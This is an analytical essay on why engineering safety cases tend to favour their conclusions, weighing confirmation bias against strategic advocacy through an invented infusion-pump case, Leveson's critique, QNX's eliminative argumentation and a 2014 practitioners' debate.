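# Why safety cases come out one-sided: cognitive bias or strategic advocacy

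## What a safety case is and what makes one one-sided

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies and public bodies write safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms, railways, aircraft, cars and medical devices, often because a regulator must accept one before the system can go into service. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

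Critics have long complained that safety cases favour their own conclusion. They disagree about why, and some engineers doubt that it matters.

*Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for companies that make drug pumps, describes three elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement about a property of the system or of some part of it. Evidence is information such as test data, analysis or expert opinion. An argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. Claims come in layers and grow more specific towards the evidence. The top-level claim is usually that the system is acceptably safe.

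Official definitions differ on whether the author has to establish that claim. The UK's Military Aviation Authority defines a safety case as a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that an air system is safe. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation refers to documents that describe a site's hazards and the measures against them, and does not mention showing that the site is safe. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), written by practitioners in the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, compares these definitions and prefers the nuclear one. It considers a well-evidenced case successful even if it fails to establish its top-level claim, because people learn from it that the system is not ready.

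Few authors are free to see it that way. The author is usually the system's developer or operator, or a contractor paid by one of them, and the business cannot operate without approval. FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) covers the usual American route to market for infusion pumps, in which a maker cannot sell a new device until FDA has found it substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A British gas transporter cannot convey gas until the Health and Safety Executive accepts its safety case, and in Australia nobody may build or run an offshore petroleum facility without a safety case in force.

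The reviewer's stake is different. A regulator earns nothing from the sale of a pump, but it faces injury reports and recalls if it approves a bad one, and patients go without if it refuses a good one. Some reviewers are less detached. Hawkins counts as independent anyone who took no part in developing the safety case, including the author's colleagues at the same company.

### An invented infusion pump

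Many authors draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its symbols. A rectangle, called a goal, holds a claim. A circle, called a solution, holds a reference to evidence. Other shapes hold the strategy for breaking a claim down, the context in which it applies, and any assumptions or justifications. Arrows run from each claim to whatever supports it.

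An invented example, much smaller than a real case, will serve for the rest of the discussion. A company has built a pump that feeds drugs into a patient's vein at a programmed rate, and its engineers write the following:

- **Goal 1 (top-level claim):** The pump is acceptably safe for routine use with adult patients on a hospital ward.
  - *Context:* Routine use means flow rates from 1 to 500 millilitres an hour, with any of the fluids on the label.
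  - *Strategy:* Argue that the design controls each hazard in the hazard log.
  - *Assumption:* The hazard log is complete. It lists two hazards, a wrong dose and air in the line.
  - **Goal 2:** The pump delivers within 5% of the programmed rate.
    - *Solution:* Report on flow-accuracy tests.
  - **Goal 3:** The pump stops and sounds an alarm before air in the line can reach the patient.
    - *Solution:* Report on air-alarm tests.

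Each set of arrows is an assertion by the author. The arrows below Goal 1 mean that if Goals 2 and 3 are true, so is Goal 1, and the arrow below Goal 2 means that the test report is enough to show that Goal 2 is true. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that drawing the arrows does not make these assertions true. The diagram makes the reasoning easy to inspect, and a reader can see at once that the whole argument depends on the hazard log. (FDA's list of what can go wrong with a pump has eight groups of causes, from software faults to tampering.) But the core notation has no symbol for evidence against a claim. The 2021 edition added an optional extension for recording challenges.

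### Where the pump case can become one-sided

A safety case is one-sided when it represents the evidence for safety more fully than the evidence against it that exists or could easily be found. A case can argue that a system is safe without being one-sided. Hawkins gives the example of a safety case for an insulin pump. The case's author learns from experience with earlier pumps that some patients have allergic reactions to the materials, a hazard missing from the hazard log. This is counter-evidence, meaning evidence that lowers confidence in one of the case's claims. The author adds the hazard to the log and a new sub-claim to the argument. The case still argues that the pump is safe, but it now accounts for the counter-evidence.

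The invented case can become one-sided before any data exist, through the choice of tests. Suppose the engineers measure flow at 25, 100 and 300 millilitres an hour, at room temperature, and every result is within 5%. They don't test 1 millilitre an hour, where a small slip in the mechanism would be a large share of the dose. An alert reviewer should catch this gap, since FDA recommends testing at the limits of a pump's operating range and under changes of temperature, pressure and fluid thickness. The maker still controls subtler choices. FDA accepts tests on "representative" combinations of pump and tubing if the maker explains why they are representative, and an author can choose the tubing with which the pump performs best.

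A safety case can also become one-sided through the way engineers interpret ambiguous results. Say the engineers do test at 1 millilitre an hour, and one pump in twenty delivers 12% too much for the first hour before it settles. The technician's notes mention that the tubing may have been badly seated. The notes fit a set-up error, but they also fit a pump that over-delivers when it starts slowly. The engineers choose the first reading, discard the run, repeat it and record a pass. That reading was convenient, because nobody went back to check the tubing on the nineteen pumps that passed. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group calls this habit disconfirmation bias: people scrutinise evidence that goes against their beliefs and readily accept evidence that agrees with them. Even a set-up error would not clear the pump, because a nurse could also seat the tubing badly, and FDA counts set-up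 that users find difficult as a source of hazard in its own right.

The choice of what to report can also make a safety case one-sided. The engineers run the air alarm sixty times with salt solution, and it sounds in time on every run. They run it another sixty times with a thick nutrient solution, also on the label, and it sounds late on three. Under Goal 3 they cite only the first series. Their report on that series is entirely accurate, but Goal 3 is false as written because it covers every fluid on the label. The reviewer has no way of knowing that the second series exists.

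American law addresses this last move directly. The US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires anyone who submits a device by this route to state that they believe the data are truthful and accurate and "no material fact has been omitted". FDA's form, *Premarket Notification Truthful And Accurate Statement*, requires the signature of a responsible person at the firm, not a hired consultant. It would be hard to call three late alarms immaterial. But the signer may sincerely regard the discarded run as a spoiled test, so the statement does much less to prevent that omission, and it does almost nothing about the test that nobody ran.

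### Three causes that leave the same document

The possible causes of gaps like these differ in whether the author believes the top-level claim and whether the author knows of evidence that the case leaves out. "Evidence" here includes a test that the author skipped for fear of the result.

| Cause | Does the author believe the claim? | Does the author know of evidence left out? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | Yes, or is at least testing it in good faith | No |
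| Motivated reasoning | Yes, in part because the author wants it to be true | Not as such; the author may have seen it and sincerely explained it away |
| Strategic advocacy | Perhaps, but the selection does not depend on it | Yes |

Confirmation bias is the unintended tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that favour what one already believes or is testing. In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research, Nickerson (1998) treats lack of awareness as fundamental to the concept and contrasts the bias with the work of attorneys, who build one-sided cases on purpose. People show the bias even when they have no personal stake in whether a hypothesis is true.

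Motivated reasoning is sincere reasoning that is biased towards a conclusion because the reasoner wants it to be true. Nickerson treats it as the motivated form of confirmation bias. It has its own row here because it is how a reward for approval could distort an honest engineer's work. Kunda (1990) argues in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people who want a particular answer still try to be rational. They look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion only if they find one. They do not notice that they have consulted only part of what they know. Because they need such a justification, they accept the unwelcome answer when the contrary evidence is strong enough.

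Strategic advocacy is the deliberate selection and presentation of evidence to win approval, whatever the author privately believes. An engineer who leaves three late alarms out of a pump's safety case may be quite sure that the pump is safe and may think the omission spares the reviewer a distraction. It is still advocacy, because the engineer knows about the alarms and chose to leave them out.

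Three different engineers could have left out the test at 1 millilitre an hour. The first set out to show that the pump is accurate, thought of the rates nurses use most, and tested those. The second thought of the lowest rate but badly wanted the launch to go ahead, and became convinced that the test would add little because so few patients need that rate. The third had seen a prototype over-deliver at that rate and kept it off the test plan. All three would submit the same report, with the same three flow rates and the same passes.

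Even in the laboratory, psychologists have difficulty identifying the source of a biased judgement. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) discusses the observational equivalence problem, which is that people usually already believe what they want to be true, so the same biased judgement can come from either the belief or the desire. It describes an experiment by Celniker and Ditto that tried to separate the two. Participants stated separately whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then judged the methods of a fictitious study of that policy, some without knowing its results. Both belief and desire contributed to the bias. Nobody can run such an experiment on the person who wrote a finished safety case. Nickerson adds that deliberate and unwitting selection are clearly different in concept but hard to distinguish in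 practice.

Readers can rarely tell from the text of a safety case why it is one-sided. Test logs, earlier drafts, emails and sworn testimony sometimes show why, but investigators seldom obtain them until after a serious accident, such as the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006.

### One-sided and false

A safety case is one-sided if it misrepresents the evidence that could have been obtained, even if its top-level claim is true. If somebody ran the test at 1 millilitre an hour, the pump might pass easily, but the case would still have been one-sided. A case can also be balanced but wrong, if its author searches hard for counter-evidence and reports everything but is mistaken about a hazard that nobody could have foreseen.

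A one-sided safety case makes it harder for a reviewer to tell a safe pump from an unsafe one. In Nickerson's terms, a result is informative only if its probability when the claim is true differs from its probability when the claim is false. The reviewer multiplies their prior odds by the ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, to get the new odds.

As an invented example, suppose a reviewer starts out 80% confident that the pump is accurate over its whole range, which is odds of 4 to 1. An accurate pump would pass the three middle-range tests 99% of the time, and a pump that goes wrong only at low rates would pass them 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so passing all three tests raises the reviewer's confidence from 80% to only about 81%. If the engineers had instead tested at 1 millilitre an hour, where an accurate pump passes 95%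 of the time and a faulty one 10%, the ratio would be 9.5. A pass would then have raised confidence to about 97%, though the report would have recorded it in the same way.

Three positions on one-sided safety cases recur in the literature. The cognitive explanation, which Hawkins associates mainly with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, is that an author who starts from the claim that the system is safe will, in good faith, find mostly what supports it. The advocacy explanation is that authors gain from approval and write to get it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) raises this worry about AI developers who set out to demonstrate the safety of their own systems instead of assessing it impartially. The defence of advocacy is that a case may argue for safety alone as long as someone else argues the opposite before anyone decides. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group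 considers this defence by comparing the process to a court.

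## How a stated safety claim can bias the search for evidence

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began studying safety cases after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster of 2010, when many people were urging the United States to adopt them. She was an expert consultant to the presidential commission on the oil spill. She read everything she could find about safety cases and wrote a paper against adopting them. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe.

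Leveson's main objection to safety cases is that someone asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is safe. She listed this confirmation bias first among her reasons for opposing safety cases in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on the System Safety mailing list. She wrote that it leads to incorrect safety cases, and that most of the published ones she had seen were incorrect. She thinks reviewers have the same bias, so a second reader is a weak safeguard. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group quotes her remedy from the 2011 paper, which is that certification should become an attempt to show that the system is unsafe.

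This argument applies even if a safety case's authors are honest and don't care about approval. The engineers at the invented pump company could be on fixed salaries and have no stake in the launch, but they would still be told to support the claim that the pump delivers within 5% of the programmed rate. This explanation can be tested by asking the same engineers to argue the opposite. If the task itself causes the gaps, they should find new counter-evidence.

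Many people who work on safety cases accept this part of her criticism. Hawkins restates it and adds that a good safety case must also examine why the system may be unsafe. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins dismiss some objections to safety cases as resting on false premises, such as the idea that they are only ever written at the end of development, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, discusses assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases. He says that evaluating them involves working out how much a known doubt about one part weakens the whole, and allowing for fallible human judgement. He writes that the second problem is mainly a matter of countering confirmation bias. Even Wilkinson, a former North Sea regulator who calls her paper flawed, grants in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*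 that she makes important points about the bias. These are expert opinions, which make the mechanism plausible but don't show how often it operates or how much evidence people miss because of it.

### Definitions that ask for a conclusion

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group traces part of the problem to the definitions that specify what authors should produce. The UK Civil Aviation Authority asks for enough arguments and evidence "to demonstrate that a facility, facilities or organisation is/are adequately safe". Scott and Krombolz's definition requires a "convincing and valid argument" that critical claims about the system are justified, and the military definition requires a "compelling" case. All of these definitions require an engineer to support one conclusion, and none requires evidence against it.

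According to the working group, authors often collect, analyse and organise only the supporting evidence. They may not pursue opposing evidence as far, and they rarely build it into an explicit argument that the system is unsafe.

The order of work makes this worse, because an author usually starts the safety case while the system is still in development, when many of its claims have no evidence yet. The working group calls these aspirational claims. The company then plans tests and analyses to supply the missing evidence. The group warns that the claims can become self-fulfilling prophecies unless somebody reviews them critically and the planned work is broad enough to find counter-evidence. In the pump company, someone writes Goal 2 while the pump is still a set of drawings. Months later, an engineer sees the heading "Evidence for Goal 2" in the test plan and asks which tests would support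 it. That question naturally leads to tests at three ordinary flow rates. An engineer who asked where the pump is most likely to deliver the wrong dose would probably choose different tests.

Expectation can also distort how people treat evidence after the tests. The group describes an observer-expectancy effect, in which someone unconsciously misreads the data to get the result they expect, and an ostrich effect, in which someone fails to register obvious bad news. It also describes a conservatism bias, in which an author who has worked on a case for years may dismiss a rising number of failures in service because they contradict an earlier calculation that the case relies on.

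The group therefore treats the definition of a safety case and unintentional bias as separate causes of one-sidedness. It proposes a definition that covers a system's unsafe characteristics as well as its safe ones, but expects unintentional bias to persist after the wording changes. It is also wary of Leveson's reversal, because looking only for evidence of danger could bias a case in the negative direction. The group distinguishes this bias from dishonesty, calling the deliberate overlooking of contrary evidence "a completely different human trait".

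The group says only that definitions "may be contributing" to bias, and it does not compare actual safety cases. Such a comparison seems possible, because the UK's nuclear regulator, unlike its military counterpart, does not ask authors to show that anything is safe. If definitions matter much, nuclear safety cases should contain more counter-evidence than military ones, after allowing for other differences between the two industries.

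### When a passing test can expose an error

In the classic experiment on how people test their own ideas, reported in *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*, Wason (1960) told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a simple rule. To discover the rule, the students proposed other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set obeyed it. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. A typical student might think the rule was "numbers that go up by two", propose 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, hear "yes" each time, and announce that rule. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six of the 29 found it without first announcing a wrong one.

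Chris Hobbs, an engineer at BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical equipment, plays a version of this game with people in his industry. In *Paint the Iceberg Yellow*, an interview on the Embedded podcast, he describes showing them 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and asking for the rule. They try 12, 14 and 16 and propose even numbers. When he says this is wrong, they try 18, 20 and 22 and propose adding two. Hobbs has seen players go past 40 before somebody said 137 to be awkward and learned that it was allowed. The players had nothing to gain from a wrong rule. This is an anecdote, but it suggests that technical training does not prevent people from testing only numbers that fit their guess.

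Does the experiment show that people try to protect their beliefs? Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought that a simpler habit could explain it. To test a hypothesis, people examine cases that fit it. Klayman and Ha called this a positive test strategy and argued that it is often a sensible one. Whether a positive test can expose an error depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth:

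| The hypothesis is | Can a case that fits it expose the error? | Can a case that does not fit it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | No | Yes |
| Too broad | Yes | No |
| Partly too narrow and partly too broad | Yes | Yes |

Wason's students had too narrow a hypothesis. Any three numbers that go up by two are also in increasing order, so a student who tried only such numbers could never be told "no".

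The hazard log in the pump case is too narrow in the same way, because it lists only a wrong dose and air in the line. The engineers could spend years confirming that both hazards are real and improving the controls on them without learning that some patients are allergic to the tubing. To discover the allergy, they would have to consider hazards that are not on the list.

Goal 2 is wrong in the opposite direction. It claims accuracy from 1 to 500 millilitres an hour, but suppose the pump is accurate only from 5 upwards. The claim is then too broad, and only a test inside the claimed range, between 1 and 5, can expose the error. If the engineers drew three flow rates at random from the whole range, there would be about a 2% chance that at least one fell between 1 and 5. If they chose rates at which they expected the pump to do well, the chance would be lower still.

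Klayman and Ha pointed out that "seeking disconfirmation" can mean examining cases that the hypothesis excludes or examining cases in which one expects it to fail. For Goal 2, these are different tests. An engineer who doubted the pump would first test it at 1 millilitre an hour, which the claim covers, whereas a test at 600 millilitres an hour falls outside the claim and cannot refute it. The complaint that authors run positive tests is therefore too crude for claims like Goal 2. The damage comes from choosing the conditions that look likely to pass from among those the claim covers.

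Klayman and Ha also worked out when positive tests are more efficient. Suppose there are *N* possible cases, and the hypothesis picks out *n* of them. The property also belongs to *n* cases, but not exactly the same ones. The hypothesis then wrongly includes some number of cases, *e*, and wrongly leaves out the same number. Testing a random case that fits the hypothesis exposes an error with probability *e*/*n*, while testing one that does not fit exposes an error with probability *e*/(*N* − *n*). The positive test is therefore more likely to expose an error when *n* is less than half of *N*, as it is when the property is rare.

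Leveson's reversal can help because danger is usually rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 combinations of flow rate, fluid and temperature make the pump unsafe. Engineers who set out to support "the pump is safe" and test combinations at random will find a dangerous one 2% of the time. If they instead test the 20 combinations that worry them most, and half of those are dangerous, they will find a danger 50% of the time. They are still running positive tests, but of the hypothesis that the pump is unsafe under particular conditions. The reversal helps only if the engineers can guess where the danger lies better than chance.

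The laboratory work supports only part of Leveson's argument. Wason's students invented their own hypotheses, whereas a company hands its engineers a claim and asks them to support it. That instruction might strengthen the habit of seeking confirming evidence, though professional standards and knowledge of past accidents might weaken it. Testing this would require an experiment that varies the task given to real engineers.

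### Asking engineers why the system is unsafe

*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports an experiment on whether the notation an author uses influences the structure of the argument. Hobbs later cited it as "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation leads to confirmation bias, a danger that Charles Haddon-Cave had also warned of in his report on the loss of the Nimrod. The experiment is at best indirect support for Leveson, because arguments can differ in structure even when their authors looked equally hard for counter-evidence.

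More telling evidence comes from Hobbs's own company, QNX. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, Hobbs (2019) reports that QNX prepared six safety cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016, all of which satisfied the outside auditors. The company wrote each argument twice, as a GSN version because auditors expected one and as a Bayesian belief network to convince its own safety engineers. A Bayesian belief network is a diagram that assigns probabilities to claims, so an author can record how doubtful each one is.

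For the 2018 certification of the same product, QNX switched to eliminative argumentation, a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. An author who uses it lists reasons to doubt each claim and then tries to remove them. Confidence in the claim comes from the doubts that the author has eliminated. Engineers raise doubts of three kinds, which the pump's Goal 2 can illustrate:

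- A **rebutting** doubt is a reason to think that the claim is false. The pump may deliver too much at 1 millilitre an hour.
- An **undermining** doubt is a reason to think that the evidence is wrong. The scale in the flow tests may have been out of calibration.
- An **undercutting** doubt accepts the evidence and questions the step from it to the claim. The pump may have passed at three flow rates and still be inaccurate at others.

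QNX kept the GSN diagrams and added these doubts to them. Hobbs describes the change as putting confirmation bias to good use, because engineers who have to argue that the system is unsafe will tend to find problems. The team found more than twenty that had been overlooked in the earlier cases, some in the company's procedures and some technical. Engineers fixed the trivial ones at once. For those that would take longer to fix, QNX filed thirteen concession requests with its certification body, TÜV Rheinland. In a concession request, a company admits that it does not fully comply with some paragraph of a standard and sets out a plan to correct this.

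One of the problems concerned static analysis, an automatic check of program code for likely errors. QNX's rules require programmers to publish the results whenever they send a code change for review. In earlier years the people preparing the safety case had asked whether programmers followed the rule. The programmers said yes, and an audit of some randomly chosen reviews supported their answer. In 2018 the question changed to whether anyone could think of an occasion when the rule was not followed, and some programmers could. When a reviewer sent code back for changes, the programmer did not always publish new results with the revised version. This had bothered the programmers who reported it for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to mention.

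QNX also sends customers a regular document about bugs that could affect safety. Staff would have said yes if asked whether it went out regularly. The team instead listed three doubts about the document: that it was incomplete, inaccurate, or late. They could not rule out lateness, and when they investigated, they found that the company had not always kept to its schedule. The team also listed doubts about fault injection, in which testers deliberately corrupt a running system to see how it responds. One was that the artificial faults did not resemble the random errors that occur in the field. This was partly true, and QNX began making the tests more realistic.

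All this is what we would expect if Leveson is right, and two details fit the cognitive explanation particularly well. Hobbs says that nobody intended to mislead. He adds in a podcast interview with Embedded that, at the companies he works for, the bonuses of engineers on safety-critical products never depend on delivering on time. The company still needed its certificate, but the engineers lacked the most obvious personal reward for cutting corners. In all six earlier cases, the Bayesian networks had given authors a place to record doubt, and the problems still went unnoticed. Giving somebody the job of looking for doubts seems to have mattered more.

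The evidence has serious limits. It comes from one company, in an account by an employee who promotes the method. Nobody prepared a second case in 2018 by the old method, so we can't tell how many of the problems any fresh review would have found. A team may also work harder when it tries something new. Hobbs does not report how many problems each earlier case had uncovered or how many hours each one took, and he concedes that ordinary audits could have found all the examples he describes. His account is somewhat more credible because a vendor has little to gain from announcing that its certified product had more than twenty undetected problems, though the announcement also lets the company advertise how careful it has become.

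The static analysis story also suggests a slightly different mechanism. The programmers already knew about the missing results and needed only a question that made a small worry worth mentioning. The author's search was still biased, because the old question was likely to get a yes and the author stopped there. But part of the gain at QNX may have come from better communication, and a lone engineer writing out doubts at a desk might not match it.

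Hobbs tells Embedded that authors must put the argument together before they look for evidence, because otherwise they get confirmation bias. At QNX they show the argument, without evidence, to everyone with a stake in it and ask whether it would convince them if the evidence existed. This addresses a different danger from the one Leveson complains about, although the two positions sound opposed. An author who already has the evidence can shape an argument around it and leave out any claim it fails to support. If the company has agreed in advance that it must show accuracy at every flow rate on the label, the author cannot quietly narrow the claim after a bad result. Agreeing on the argument early does not stop engineers from choosing easy tests, so QNX also attaches doubts to each claim.

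### The 2014 dispute over confirmation bias

Leveson's posts to the System Safety mailing list in early 2014 drew replies from engineers who write and assess safety cases. Rae (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, sorted the worries about safety cases into six categories and identified one as a scientific disagreement over whether making the safety argument explicit increases confirmation bias and so makes good review harder.

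Peter Ladkin, who teaches logic at Bielefeld University, objected to the term "confirmation bias" itself. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (Ladkin, 2014) defines it in four steps: you believe something, act as if it were true, experience the world as if it were true, and end up believing it more strongly for that reason alone. On this definition the bias has little to do with writing a safety case, because people act on a safety case after somebody has accepted it. If the world then behaves as the case says, the people who wrote it have achieved what they wanted. Ladkin also thought it hard to accuse people of bias when they have reached the truth. The physicist Robert Millikan, for example, set out to find a single value for the charge on the electron, and such a value exists.

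Leveson answered that this was not the definition in the psychological literature and asked for references. She was right about the definition, since psychologists such as Nickerson apply the term to how people seek and interpret evidence, whether or not they act on a belief. On the matter of truth, another participant, Derek Jones, replied to Ladkin that all the turkeys on the farm suffer from confirmation bias, including the one that gets a pardon. For safety cases, Jones's argument is the stronger one, because a search for evidence can be one-sided even when the claim turns out to be true.

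In reply to Leveson's request, Ladkin cited a study which, by his account, found that confirmation bias played no part in people's ability to detect logical fallacies. Even if that is true, most of her argument still holds, because a fallacy is a fault in the reasoning on the page. A perfect logician could read the pump case without learning of a hazard that nobody had put in the log.

Ladkin had a stronger argument when he questioned whether safety cases are any worse than the alternative. Leveson preferred prescriptive regulation, in which authorities set the procedures a developer must follow. Ladkin replied that assessors under either system receive much the same documents, full of arguments and evidence, and probably meet a couple of the people who wrote them, so any bias should affect them equally. He knew of companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment to civil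 aviation authorities and in safety-case proceedings. He had also noticed no systematic effect of the bias in decades of teaching students to assess arguments, or in his work with professional assessors.

He did see vague regulation distort judgement. One international standard let developers rely on software's past record if they had "adequate documentation" of it, but few people knew what counted as adequate, so assessors came under pressure to accept too little.

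Most of these observations concern people who assess arguments, but the cognitive explanation starts with the people who write them. By the time two regulators receive the same document, its author has already decided which tests to run. Ladkin's impressions of students are also less reassuring than they seem, because he was describing people who had learned what he taught them. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, by Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, reports an experiment with most of the national risk analysts in one European country, in which training reduced their bias. So even professional risk analysts had the bias, and Ladkin may have rarely seen it because his students had been taught well.

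Les Chambers, who had written the safety case for a control system in an Asian underground railway, agreed with Leveson about confirmation bias but argued that it affects every form of regulation. The developer always makes statements to a regulator and supplies evidence, which can be selective even when it is true. He thought prescriptive rules mostly establish that the developer completed the required steps, and that a well-kept record of a review is little evidence that the review was good. He asked Leveson how prescription would reduce the bias, and for a real case in which it had.

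Leveson answered, without giving an example, that someone who must follow a specific process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the process does not let them choose what to tell the regulator or ignore negative evidence.

Her answer works for some of the gaps in the pump case but not others. If a regulation required a test at 1 millilitre an hour, engineers would have to run it even if they would never have thought of it themselves. This is a real advantage, because much of the harm from a stated claim comes from its effect on which tests engineers choose. But they would still have to interpret the results, for example by deciding whether to count the run in which the tubing may have been badly seated. A rule also covers only the hazards its writers knew about.

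Some evidence suggests that procedures can strengthen the bias. *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control room scenarios* (2018) re-analysed data from a simulator study of five crews of licensed nuclear operators in situations that their procedures did not fully cover. The operators showed confirmation bias, and the existence and design of the procedures amplified it. The sample was small, and running a reactor in an emergency differs from gathering evidence for a regulator, but the result still counts against Leveson's unqualified statement that following a process removes the problem.

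Accident statistics could not settle the question either. Leveson pointed out that civil aviation has one of the best safety records of any industry and relies on prescriptive regulation. But in the same discussion she called it "dicey at best" to link countries' accident rates to how they regulate, because the countries differ in so many other ways. Rae, who was more sympathetic to safety cases, agreed that nobody could separate the effect of regulation from that of other factors. He proposed smaller experiments instead, such as testing whether an explicit argument helps or hinders a reviewer looking for weaknesses, and how far a reviewer can be primed to believe that a system is probably safe.

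The best counterexample to the cognitive explanation came from Tracy White, an engineer who had written a number of safety cases. White (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, accepts that an author starts out intending to argue that the system is safe, and asks who would begin without that expectation. White had once prepared a case for an emergency door release on a passenger train. An official inquiry into a rail accident at Waterfall, in Australia, had recommended the device, so White assumed it was an improvement and set out to argue that. But the evidence showed that the train would be safer overall with the device removed or disabled, so White could not make the intended claim. White added that an author who ignores unwelcome results is showing "just dishonesty", and that developers working under prescriptive rules can do the same.

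The case shows that a stated claim does not determine the outcome. It also fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, in which strong enough evidence overrides a favoured conclusion. White's analysis compared the train with and without the device. That kind of comparison can support or contradict a safety claim, whereas three flow tests in the middle of a pump's range can hardly contradict one. White presents a choice between following the evidence and being dishonest, but an author may have no unfavourable result to ignore, like the engineers who honestly blamed the tubing or never thought of testing the lowest rate.

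## How rewards for approval can turn authors into advocates

According to the advocacy explanation, the dishonesty White complained about is a predictable result of how companies win approval. The author benefits from approval, knows more about the system than the reviewer does, and decides what the reviewer sees.

If the invented pump company reports the three late alarms from its nutrient solution tests, the reviewer may refuse the pump or demand a new alarm. Even a company that isn't unusually dishonest might therefore leave them out. In the 2014 debate, Chambers quoted a rule of thumb from computer security that 10% of people will never commit a given crime, 10% make a living from it, and the rest are opportunists. He added that security engineers expect dishonesty as the normal case, while safety engineers "too often hope for the best".

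### Who gains and who pays

Developers gain most directly from approval. The pump company earns nothing from the pump until FDA clears it, and most of the harm from a late alarm would fall on patients.

An operator usually has more to lose from an accident, which may destroy its plant and kill its own staff. But it has often paid for the plant before it asks for approval, and an idle plant costs money every day.

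A consultant who writes a safety case for a fee may earn the same whatever the regulator decides, but the client chooses who writes the next one. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group quotes Haddon-Cave's complaint that safety cases tend to give "the answer that the customer or designer wants". Large projects put more customers between the engineer and the regulator. Chambers worked on Taiwan's high-speed railway for a subcontractor five companies down the chain from the rail authority. Bad news from the bottom of such a chain has to pass through several firms, each trying to please the firm above it.

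Individual engineers get little of the profit from approval, and they may face personal consequences for signing a false statement. The company's incentive to win approval reaches them mainly through deadlines, promotions and reprimands. That incentive explains one-sided safety cases less well where it doesn't reach the engineers, as at QNX, where, according to Hobbs, nobody meant to mislead.

### When concealment pays

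A simple model shows when a company gains by hiding a flaw that it knows about. Hiding the flaw raises the chance of approval by some amount, *r*. Approval is worth *V* to the company, minus *A*, the accident costs it can expect to pay if the flawed system goes into service. There is also a chance, *d*, that somebody discovers the concealment, in which case the company pays a penalty, *F*. Hiding the flaw pays if

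*r*(*V* − *A*) > *dF*

Suppose leaving out the late alarms raises the pump's chance of approval from 60% to 90%, so *r* is 0.3. Approval is worth £10 million. The expected accident cost is £0.5 million, for example from a 2% chance of paying £25 million in compensation. The penalty for concealment is £20 million. All these figures are invented.

Hiding the alarms then gains the company 0.3 × £9.5 million, or £2.85 million. The company does better to hide them if the expected penalty is smaller than this gain, and to report them if it is larger. The expected penalty is £1 million if the chance of detection is 5% and £4 million if it is 20%, and it equals the gain at 14.25%.

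The result depends heavily on who pays for accidents, because *A* includes only the costs that fall on the company. If the full expected harm to patients and hospitals were £8 million, a company that had to pay for all of it would gain only £0.6 million from concealment. Even a 5% chance of detection would then deter it.

The company could also fix the alarm. If a repair cost less than £1 million and gave the pump the same 90% chance of approval, the company would do better to make the repair than to hide the flaw, even if the chance of detection were only 5%. The model therefore predicts that companies will hide flaws that are expensive to repair and fix the rest.

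A company that suspects a flaw can also avoid confirming it. If its engineers suspect that the alarm is slow with nutrient solution, they can test it only with salt solution. There is then no record of late alarms for the company to hide or an investigator to find. This brings the chance of detection close to zero, so even a huge penalty has little effect.

The model represents a company as a single person who knows the odds and doesn't mind lying, but real employees have to guess the odds, and many of them are uncomfortable lying.

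### Did industry want safety cases as a way round the rules?

If safety cases give advocates more freedom, we would expect some companies to prefer them to rules that specify how to analyse hazards. Leveson reported in 2014 that this was happening in the United States. After she published her paper against safety cases, government employees, company lawyers and engineers began to call her. She concluded that some of the companies promoting safety cases wanted to escape the rigorous procedural standards in their industries. They seemed to think that they could write anything they liked in a safety case, avoid spending time and money on hazard analysis, and use whatever design features they wanted. Most of these companies were in industries without a good safety culture.

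She described this as "only my personal experience" and named no companies. People who telephone a critic of safety cases are also likely to have complaints about them. White replied that a safety case covers hazard identification and compliance with standards, so anyone who expects it to replace regulation has misunderstood it. On Chambers's underground railway project, the industry standard prescribed the engineering process in detail and also required a safety case.

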